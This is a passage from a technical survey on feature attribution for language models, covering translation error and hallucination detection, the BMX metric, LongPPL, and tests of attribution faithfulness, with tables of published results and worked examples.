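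An unfaithful explanation that finds the right words is still useful for locating errors, or for feeding the word scores back into the metric, as a method called BMX does. Understanding why the metric fails requires a faithful explanation.

### Finding errors without explaining a metric

Other systems look for errors directly. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) describes entries to a competition that included detecting exact error spans. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to produce a quality score, the types of error and a description of them.

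The translation model's own behavior may also help identify wrong words. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, checked whether a model behaves differently when it produces a wrong word. They tested ten signals of this behavior on three models and 12 translation directions. They did not explain a quality metric, and most of their signals are not attribution scores.

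One signal is surprisal, the negative log-probability of the generated token. Another is how much surprisal varies under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Sarti and colleagues measured this as the variance over ten runs. They also measured attention entropy, or how evenly the model spreads its attention over the preceding text.

For comparison, they tested XCOMET, a metric that learned from human-marked error spans to label each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. They added a version that uses the total probability of an error:

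$$s = p(\text{minor}) + p(\text{major}) + p(\text{critical})$$

If a token has a 0.45 probability of being correct and probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 for the three kinds of error, its most probable label is "correct". The confidence-weighted version gives it 0.55, so a user can still flag it.

The table shows average precision, which summarises a ranking's precision over all thresholds. The random baseline scores differently on each dataset because the share of tokens marked as errors differs.

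| Signal | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Attention entropy, average over heads | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Attention entropy, maximum over heads | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance of surprisal under dropout | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, labels only | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
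| XCOMET-XXL, confidence-weighted | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Attention entropy was at or near chance. This is consistent with the success of attention in explaining metrics, because entropy measures only how widely a model spreads its attention, not which words receive it. The two results also come from different models, one that writes the translation and one that rates it.

Variance under dropout was the best unsupervised signal wherever Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues could test it, and it beat XCOMET's plain labels. They could not test it on WMT24 because the translation model, Aya23, has no dropout in its layers. The plain labels did badly because they miss many errors. On English–Italian translations from DivEMT, 51–60% of the tokens that XCOMET flagged were errors, but it found only 26–32% of all errors. Weighting the labels by confidence solved much of this problem and gave the best results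 on every dataset.

In QE4PE, six professional translators per language corrected the same texts, so the methods can be compared with people. When Sarti and colleagues scored each translator's changes against those of the other five, the average F1 was 0.41. Confidence-weighted XCOMET reached 0.37 with the best threshold, and variance under dropout reached 0.34.

The translators often disagreed about what to change. In a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, the model had translated the idiom literally into an Italian phrase about making an extra jump. One translator replaced the phrase with an Italian idiom, while another rewrote the entire sentence. As Sarti and colleagues included more translators, variance under dropout more closely matched the number who had changed each word, and eventually did so better than XCOMET's plain labels. With only one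 translator's changes as the standard, the uncertainty ranges of the best methods largely overlapped, so a different translator could have produced a different ranking.

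## Can attribution improve the scoring of text without a reference?

A quality metric's attribution scores show which words lowered its rating, and a developer can use these scores to adjust the rating. Other methods apply attribution to the model that wrote the text, because a translation that depends little on its source may be made up. A third approach keeps a standard measure such as perplexity but gives more weight to the most important tokens.

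### Feeding word scores back into a metric

Experts who evaluate translations often mark errors word by word, and a formula turns their marks into a score for the whole text. Leiter, Nguyen and Eger (2022), in *BMX*, do the same with attribution scores. Their method works with any metric:

1. Run the metric to get its rating of the text, $s_0$.
2. Explain the rating with LIME, SHAP or erasure (leave-one-out), which gives a score $\phi_i$ to each of the $n$ words the metric read.
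3. Combine the word scores into one number with a power mean, $M_p$.
4. Mix that number with the original rating, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad s_1 = w\,s_0 + (1-w)\,M_p$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score. The formula needs positive numbers, so BMX shifts all the scores up if any is negative, and adds a tiny constant.

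Leiter and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "Ich habe einen Hund" ("I have a dog") as "I have a cat". The metric's rating is 0.6. The words in each sentence score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, in order, so "Hund" and "cat" both get zero. The average is 0.275, and with $w = 0.8$ (chosen here for illustration) the new rating is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.535. With $p = -1$, the two zeros make the mean almost zero, and the new rating is 0.48.

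Suppose the metric rates the correct translation slightly higher, at 0.65, and all its words score 0.4. With $p = -1$, its new rating is 0.60, so the gap between the two translations grows from 0.05 to 0.12. A negative $p$ lets one bad word lower the rating a lot, as one bad word often does when a human rates the text.

If the word scores were exact Shapley values, their ordinary average would add little to the rating. Shapley values sum to the difference in rating between the full text and a fully masked one (a property called completeness), so their average is that difference divided by the number of words. Averages with other values of $p$ also depend on how evenly the scores are spread, which cannot be determined from the rating alone.

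BMX is not fully unsupervised, because $p$ and $w$ were chosen using human ratings of texts. Leiter and colleagues tried 600 values of $p$ and five of $w$ on the rated texts and took the median of the values that improved agreement with the ratings. After that, the method needs no more labels. The table shows the correlation with human judgments before and after applying BMX with LIME. The datasets use different correlation measures, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

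| Metric | Dataset | Original | With BMX |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBERTScore | WMT22, translation | 0.292 | 0.298 |
| TransQuest | WMT22, translation | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| COMET | WMT22, translation | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| XBERTScore | MQM, translation | 0.155 | 0.174 |
| COMET | MQM, translation | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| BERTScore | SummEval, summaries | 0.391 | 0.529 |
| BARTScore | SummEval, summaries | 0.528 | 0.563 |
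| BERTScore | RealSumm, summaries | 0.257 | 0.264 |
| BARTScore | RealSumm, summaries | 0.758 | 0.684 |

Attribution improved the reference-free translation metrics very little. On WMT22, BMX with SHAP added about 0.005 to the Spearman correlation of the two metrics it helped consistently. On MQM, Kendall correlation for single segments rose by an average of 0.0075 across four metrics, but two of the four got worse at ranking whole translation systems. COMET hardly changed because the combined word scores were nearly the same for most translations.

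The large gain came on SummEval, where the average Spearman correlation rose by 0.087. But BERTScore and BARTScore compare a summary with human-written ones, and SummEval supplies eleven of these per summary, so the result is not evidence about scoring without a reference. Leiter and colleagues had also tuned $p$ and $w$ on about 200 rated summaries from the same dataset. When they applied the same settings to RealSumm, whose articles come from the same source, BERTScore barely improved and BARTScore got worse. A different setting would have raised BERTScore's correlation by more than 0.3, but they found it only by checking against RealSumm's human ratings.

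BMX looks more useful as a way to adapt a metric to a small set of ratings. When Leiter and colleagues fine-tuned BARTScore on one of the small tuning sets, it became better at judging coherence but worse at judging consistency, fluency and relevance. BMX did best on those three. But BMX is slow. With LIME set to 100 altered texts and eleven references, scoring one summary takes 1,200 runs of the metric.

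### Does the translation draw on its source?

A translation model predicts each token from the source sentence and the generated prefix. Some attribution methods divide the credit for a token into shares that add up to 1, so the source's total share is easy to calculate. In 2021 Voita and colleagues proposed that models hallucinate, or write text unrelated to the source, when they rely too much on the prefix. They tested this by forcing a model to continue from random text, so they didn't establish whether the hypothesis held for hallucinations a model produces by itself.

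Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tried it on real ones. They used ALTI+, which splits the output of each transformer block into one vector per input token and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. If $c_t(x_i)$ is the share of source token $x_i$ in output token $t$, their score for a translation of $T$ tokens is

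$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i c_t(x_i)$$

and a low value counts as a warning. This is attribution proper, because it scores the input tokens for their contribution to what the model wrote. It needs neither a reference nor a second model.

The test data were 3,415 German–English translations, drawn from 1.8 million, that earlier detection methods had flagged as suspicious. Professional annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. The table shows what share of the translations each method flagged were hallucinations when its threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations. A fully detached hallucination has no support in the source.

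| Signal | Fully detached | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the translation | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| Source contribution | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| COMET-QE, a reference-free metric | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| LaBSE, similarity of sentence embeddings | 70.3% | 25.9% |

Source contribution was twice as precise as log-probability on the worst cases but no better overall. Dale and colleagues suspect that averaging over tokens is the reason. If eight tokens of a translation have a source share of 0.6 and two invented ones have 0.1, the average is still 0.5, which may not stand out. Milder translation errors had about the same source contribution as correct translations. LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the source and the translation, did better both on the worst cases and overall.

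The score can also help repair hallucinations. Dale and colleagues generated alternative translations with dropout on and kept the one with the highest source contribution. Annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, just over half of which had originally produced hallucinations. Choosing by source contribution cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5, about as much as choosing by COMET-QE. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% for COMET-QE and 56% for LaBSE.

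### A low share or an unusual pattern?

Other evidence contradicts the idea that the source's share falls in hallucinations. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a random token. They used LRP to compute the shares and found that the source's total share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations of the same sentences.

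In a normal translation, the source words with the largest scores changed as the model moved through the sentence, but in a hallucination the same few words, mostly near the beginning of the source, kept the largest scores from one output token to the next. Xu and colleagues measured this by using cosine similarity to compare the source scores of neighbouring stretches of output.

They trained a tiny classifier on these patterns, using only hallucinations they had provoked. On translations of unaltered text, it ranked a hallucination above a translation that wasn't one 91.4% of the time for German–English and 96.5% for English–Chinese. COMET-QE did so 82.4% and 89.4% of the time, and the same classifier using attention weights instead of LRP did so 70.1% and 68.6% of the time. Removing the features that measured how little the scores changed reduced the classifier's performance the most.

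Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of those test sets, far more than in ordinary use, so Xu and colleagues also translated 10,000 news sentences and checked the 20 most suspicious. Nine were hallucinations. Flagging only sentences on which their classifier and a sentence-similarity model agreed gave 89% precision, but only nine detections.

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They applied Integrated Gradients to a Romanian–English model and treated translations that people had rated below 25 out of 100 as hallucinations. Attribution scores were spread more evenly over the source in these than in translations rated above 85. The average entropy was 3.91 for the hallucinations and 3.51 for the highly rated translations, but both groups varied by about 0.5, so they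 overlapped considerably. A classifier that labelled individual tokens reached an F1 of 0.61, on the rough assumption that every token of a bad translation is hallucinated.

The two findings may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole output before measuring how concentrated they were, while Tang and colleagues looked at one output token at a time. Suppose the source and the output each have three words. In a good translation, each output word might depend entirely on a different source word, so the scores are fully concentrated at each step but even when averaged. In a hallucination, every output word might depend equally on the first two source words and not at all on the third. The scores are then less concentrated at each step than in the good translation, but more concentrated when averaged. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies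 also used different attribution methods and languages.

Tang and colleagues then trained against the pattern. They fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty on the entropy of the source scores, which they approximated with a single gradient to save time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,H\big(\mathrm{IG}^*(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ was 5. Without reference translations, they used Google Translate to translate the outputs back into Romanian and measured the overlap with the original sentences. On the sentences that had produced hallucinations, the overlap rose to 24.5 BLEU points, compared with 10.7 for a model fine-tuned without the penalty. On the well-translated sentences it rose from 35.3 to 44.9, so the penalty also improved translations that weren't hallucinations. In one example, about a journalist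 who founded a periodical, the new translation recovered the main meaning but left out the periodical's title.

Summaries pose a similar problem. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, flag possible hallucinations token by token, using only information the model already produces while generating the summary. They tested this on news summaries and report a better balance of precision and recall than competing methods that need another run of a model. Such a detector performs attribution only to the extent that it uses quantities like attention weights, which, unlike token probabilities, link the output to particular input tokens.

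Newer evidence on related signals is less encouraging. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues found that attention entropy performed close to chance at detecting translation errors, though many of those errors were much smaller than a hallucination. The hallucination studies used translation models that process the source separately from the output, whereas a chat model processes instructions, source and its own text as one sequence. Nguyen found on OLMoE that much of the attribution score can land on formatting tokens, so the threshold for the source's share would have to be reset for chat models.

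### Counting only the tokens that need distant context

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is *e* to the power of the average negative log-probability of the tokens, so lower is better. On short texts it tracks a model's performance on other tasks well, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several studies in which it failed to track how well models understand long texts. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), a technique for extending Llama-2-7B's context window cut its perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but the lower perplexity did not mean that the model could solve long arithmetic problems.

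Perplexity over a whole text can hide a model's failure to use distant context, because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. Suppose 10 tokens out of 1,000 depend on something many pages earlier, and a model that fails to use that information gives them a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.5. Perplexity over those 10 tokens rises from 2 to 50, but perplexity over the whole text rises by only about 3%.

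LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore counts only such tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, give the selection rule. A reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts every token $x_t$ twice, once with the full context and once with only a local chunk of 4,000 tokens. If $\ell$ is the negative log-probability, the selected tokens are

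$$\mathcal{K} = \big\{t : \ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) < 2,\;\; \ell^{\text{chunk}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) > 2\big\}$$

and LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on these tokens alone:

$$\mathrm{LongPPL}(M) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{K}} \ell^{\text{full}}_{M}(x_t)\Big)$$

The reference model must give the token a probability above 0.135 with the full context, and that probability must be at least 7.4 times the one it gives with the chunk. A name that goes from 0.02 to 0.5 qualifies, but a "the" that goes from 0.58 to 0.60 doesn't because the increase is too small.

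LongPPL's selection rule resembles the first step of PECoRe, which also finds output tokens whose probability depends on the context. Neither is attribution proper, because each removes a large block of context at once and doesn't identify which earlier tokens mattered. LongPPL also relies on a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, to select tokens, so it may overlook ways a text depends on distant context that this model misses. LongPPL evaluates models on existing documents rather than measuring the quality of generated text, although a metric for generated text could use a similar selection.

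According to the 2025 survey, LongPPL correlates strongly with performance on long-context tasks. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses LongPPL to track models during training, and relates it to model size and the amount of training on short and long texts. A formula fitted to four smaller model sizes predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for a larger model with an average error below 2%. Scores on RULER, a separate long-context benchmark, improved along with LongPPL.

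*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models that mix full attention with more efficient kinds, such as attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. Their losses on ordinary text were nearly identical, but their LongPPL scores differed clearly early in training, when models with a 2,048-token window did worst. The gap shrank as training went on. Limiting full attention to about 2,048 tokens made LongPPL much worse, while limiting the efficient attention barely affected it.

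LongPPL did worse than plain perplexity in a different setting. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on mathematical solutions written in 14 styles and asked which property of the solutions predicted the model's later accuracy. The solutions' perplexity, measured before fine-tuning, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, in the expected direction, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

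Prasad and colleagues suggest that their solutions were too short to benefit from a correction for long context. That explanation would fit LongPPL's usual 4,000-token chunk, but they set the local context to 64 and 256 tokens, and solutions in eight of the 14 styles averaged more than 256 tokens. They also describe LongPPL as giving more weight to tokens beyond a certain position, which differs slightly from the rule above. Perhaps the tokens that LongPPL gives less weight were informative here, since a solution is easier to learn from if the model already assigns high probability to all of it, including the parts that depend only on the previous line.

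### Weighting uncertainty by importance

A model's uncertainty can serve as a rough score for its answer. The simplest version averages the entropy of the prediction over all the tokens, but this mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give each token a weight $w_t$, so that the uncertainty of an answer is

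$$U = \sum_t w_t H_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\lVert h_t\rVert_2}{\sum_{s}\lVert h_s\rVert_2}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. The vector $h_t$ comes from a separate encoder, which Hoche and colleagues trained to place correct answers to a question close together and incorrect ones further away. Longer vectors pull harder on the position of the whole answer, so their length should indicate which tokens carry the fact.

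In an invented example, a model writes the six words "The capital of France is Paris". If it is unsure only how to begin, the entropy might be 1.5 for "The" and 0.1 for each other word. If it is unsure only about the city, the entropy is 1.5 for "Paris" and 0.1 for each other word. The plain average is 0.33 in both cases. With a weight of 0.5 on "Paris" and 0.1 on each other word, the weighted average is 0.24 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

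Hoche and colleagues tested the weights on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. The average AUROC, which is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, rose from 0.640 to 0.678. The improvement was largest on TriviaQA, from 0.669 to 0.769. On HotpotQA, however, the weights lowered the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.699, so the paper's claim that they strictly improve such methods is too strong.

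These weights describe how a different model processes the finished answer, so they are not attribution scores for the model that wrote it. A token can get a high weight regardless of what led the writing model to produce it. The training also used labels, which another language model produced by comparing the sample answers with reference answers and marking them as correct or incorrect. Scoring a new answer requires no labels or reference answers.

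### Objections to reference-free metrics

In 2022 Durmus and colleagues argued that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue may correlate well with human judgments because they reward superficial features, such as length, low perplexity or overlap with the source. Such metrics make mistakes when ranking the best systems against each other. The researchers proposed designing metrics that explicitly avoid these features.

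Deutsch and colleagues made the more basic objection the same year that a reference-free metric is in effect one model grading another. One could search for the text that the metric rates highest, and the metric would prefer it even to better text written by a person. The metric also favours systems that resemble the model inside it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) likewise lists the need for a strong grading model as a weakness of metrics based on another model's probabilities. But it also cites evidence from 2021 that a translation model can correctly rank systems that are better than itself on average.

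Attribution can help with the first objection as a diagnostic. If a metric's highest attribution scores in a summary always fall on phrases copied from the article, its developers should suspect that it rewards copying. A length bias is harder to detect this way because its effect is spread over all the words. Adding empty sentences and checking whether the rating changes is a more direct test.

Feeding the attribution scores back into the metric does not remove either problem. BMX's new rating depends entirely on how the old metric rates the text and altered versions of it. If the metric misses an error in all of those versions, so does BMX. If the metric rewards copying, copied words get high attribution scores and may raise the rating further.

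Source contribution doesn't require a second model, so it avoids any preference for systems that resemble the grader. But it measures only how much a translation depends on the source, and a misreading can depend on the source as much as a correct translation does. It can also be optimised in the way Deutsch and colleagues describe. Tang and colleagues trained a model to concentrate its source scores, and after such training, concentrated scores are weaker evidence that the model's translations are sound.

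## Does the output change when the highest-scored tokens are removed?

Every use of attribution depends on the scores identifying tokens that affect the model's output. The usual check is to remove the highest-scored tokens, run the model again and see how much the output changes. Researchers use several versions of this test, and which attribution method performs best often depends on the version.

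### The standard tests

Let $r_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored tokens of an input $x$, and $y$ the model's output. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when a tester removes those tokens. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those tokens:

$$\mathrm{comp}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r_k)$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Definitions and names vary between papers. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original probability, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls it "sensitivity".

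Deletion and insertion curves cover every value of $k$. For a deletion curve, the tester removes tokens from the highest-scored to the lowest and plots the probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input and adds the tokens in the same order, so a large area is better.

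Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry use two other measures. The top-*k* drop is comprehensiveness with log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus r_k)$$

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores instead of only the highest. The tester makes $m$ random ablations $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores $s_i$ of the tokens that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the actual probabilities and these sums:

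$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(y \mid x^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in x^{(j)}} s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Take the four-token context "Ben lives in Oslo", with scores of 3.0 for "Oslo", 1.2 for "Ben", 0.2 for "in" and 0.1 for "lives". The target is the probability of the answer "Oslo", and the probabilities are invented:

| Tokens removed or added so far | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
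| None | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Oslo | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Oslo, Ben | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Oslo, Ben, in | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| All four | 0.04 | 0.80 |

For $k = 1$, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 and the top-1 drop is log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. The area is 0.16 under the deletion curve and 0.60 under the insertion curve. Another method might swap the scores of "Ben" and "Oslo". If removing "Ben" alone leaves a probability of 0.60 and keeping "Ben" alone gives 0.05, the deletion area rises to 0.28 and the insertion area falls to 0.48, so the second ranking is worse on both curves.

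The LDS can be computed from four ablations in the table. Keeping "Ben" and "Oslo" gives a probability of 0.70, "Oslo" alone 0.52, "Ben lives in" 0.10 and "lives in" 0.06. The original scores of the remaining tokens add up to 4.2, 3.0, 1.5 and 0.3. These sums rank the ablations in the same order as the probabilities, so the LDS is 1. If the scores of "Ben" and "Oslo" are swapped, the sums become 4.2, 1.2, 3.3 and 0.3, and the LDS falls to 0.8.

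The measures score the same change differently. A fall in probability from 0.08 to 0.01 has the same top-1 drop as a fall from 0.80 to 0.10, but its comprehensiveness is 0.07 instead of 0.70.

### Why the tests need random tokens

Removing almost any text makes a model's output worse, so a large fall in probability proves little by itself. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the top-scored tokens with random ones, using this formula for how much of the prediction survives when only a set $r$ remains:

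$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction, $s(x^r)$ the score when the tester keeps only $r$, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty input. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction. If they beat 46 of 50 random pairs, their win rate is 92%.

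Basu and Chakraborty also scored steps of written reasoning, using ten recent models and six tasks. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate against random steps led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons. In 49 of these, the explanation passed on raw comprehensiveness but failed on the win rate. For Llama-70B on film reviews, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

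Raw scores are also misleading for comparing different models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the best and worst scores any ranking can reach depend on the model. Rescaling each score between those limits makes models comparable, but finding the limits takes a lot of computation.

### Which methods lead depends on the task

Huang and Chan ran deletion and insertion tests on current open models. They altered 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the model's label changed, instead of how far its probability fell. With this measure, a good ranking has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ:

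| Method | Deletion, reviews | Deletion, BoolQ | Insertion, reviews | Insertion, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.190 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.085 | 0.189 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| ReAGent | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.171 | 0.211 |
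| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.209 |

Value zeroing and attention performed best on the reviews, while the gradient methods performed best on BoolQ. On the reviews, removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed the label slightly less often than removing random ones. ReAGent's results barely differed from those of random removal, but Huang and Chan stopped it after 32 rounds to save time, far fewer than it had needed in its original tests.

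The results also conflict with earlier ones. When Jantsch and colleagues tested the same Llama model on reading comprehension, plain gradients did worse than a random ranking. On BoolQ, which also consists of questions about passages, plain gradients are among the best methods. The studies used different questions, and one measured probabilities while the other counted changed labels.

Tan and colleagues took 60 mistakes by language models and counted how many top-scored tokens they had to alter to fix each one. The average was 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, an older variant. Both methods belong to the LRP family, and both did better than plain gradients.

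Some tests barely distinguish the methods. *DePass* (2025) reports similar sufficiency for every method on short factual prompts, partly because most methods rank the few decisive tokens near the top.

### Disagreement and randomised models

Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. This disagreement is weak evidence against any one method, because the methods may explain different things.

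Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful. Some researchers have argued that two methods are unlikely to agree unless both are faithful, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that this assumes each method is faithful. Methods with similar mathematics can also share a flaw. For example, basic LRP and gradient times input give identical scores on simple ReLU networks, so their agreement there adds no evidence.

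In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't require removing tokens. They replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the scores. If the scores stay the same, they cannot depend on what the model learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that some attribution methods are insensitive to the weights. They consider attribution useful for debugging and initial audits, but insufficient where safety depends on knowing how the model computed its answer.

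Recent studies of image classifiers show that the result of this check depends on how the tester compares the two sets of scores. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the classifier's built-in explanation looks like a failure by cosine similarity, which stayed at 0.96 after randomisation, but the top tenth of its image patches overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for scores that are all positive and fairly even. For example, (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the highest score has moved from third position to first. Gradient norms and attention weights on text are also never negative, so they can have the same problem.

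Rank correlation can expose a clearer failure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the scores from a variant of LRP before and after randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Passing the check proves little, however, because a method that drew new random scores every time would also pass.

### Are the altered inputs too strange?

Like ablation scores, removal tests can give the model text so unusual that confusion alone lowers the probability. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b. They counted an altered film review as abnormal if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original reviews. These are the shares of abnormal inputs for the instruction-tuned model, over three attribution methods:

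| How the tester altered the top-scored tokens | Abnormal inputs |
|---|---|
| Replaced them with a mask token | 93–99% |
| Replaced them with a token for unknown words | 97–100% |
| Blocked attention to them | 63–81% |
| Erased them | 20–81% |
| Had another model write new words | 1–11% |

For a copy of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task, every kind of alteration made fewer than 3% of inputs abnormal. The objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose chat models than for the fine-tuned classifiers researchers used to develop many of these tests.

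Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's remedy is to replace the removed tokens with plausible ones. They hide the top-scored 10% of the tokens, and a second language model fills the gaps with words meant to change the first model's label. If the label stays the same, they hide another 10%, up to half of the text. A faithful ranking should change the label with fewer replacements. With the fine-tuned model on short film reviews, gradient norms required replacing about 34% of the tokens, compared with 45% for random scores. Integrated Gradients did no better than random, but it used only five points on its path, far fewer than it usually needs. On news articles, no method beat random by more than about two percentage points.

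The rankings of the methods were consistent across three editing models but differed with other kinds of replacement. With any plausible replacement, a label may change because of the new words, even if the old ones had little influence.

Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected words with random words from other examples instead of deleting them, which keeps the text at its original length. When Llama-3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement, which is worse than chance. The win rate of gradients stayed at about 84%, so attention did slightly better than gradients only with deletion. On long film reviews, replacement raised the win rate of attention for the same model from 71% to 92%.

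Switching between deleting tokens and replacing them changed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed features. Replacing tokens with random words from other texts also produces unnatural input, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than deletion. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests and trusting a result more when they agree. For Qwen on the same sentence task, attention won 77% of the time with deletion and 78% with replacement.

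### Models that learn what a missing token means

Another solution is to change the model instead of the test. An early version, ROAR, removes the top-scored tokens from the training data and retrains the model. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing random tokens, the top-scored tokens contained useful information. But retraining takes a lot of compute and can leak the correct labels, and the result describes the new model instead of the original.

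Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask tokens during fine-tuning so that the model can handle a text with any set of tokens missing. They leave half of every training batch unchanged and mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in each text in the other half. They then use a statistical test on the model's internal vectors to check that masked inputs still resemble those it was trained on.

"Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models" fine-tunes RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets with some of the input tokens masked. To measure faithfulness, it masks the highest-scored tokens, recomputes scores for the remaining text, and repeats. Recomputing matters because a redundant word may become important only after its duplicate is gone. Of the nine attribution measures tested, those that themselves hide tokens, such as leave-one-out, were consistently more faithful than on normally fine-tuned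 models, and generally more faithful than gradient methods. Part of the unreliability of ablation scores therefore came from models that had never learned to handle missing words.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to the pretraining of a text generator. Their Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so it learns to write by filling in hidden tokens, and the mask token comes to represent an absence of information. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$, and training must have prepared the model for that intervention. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the output's logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change that the scores predict, the first condition is

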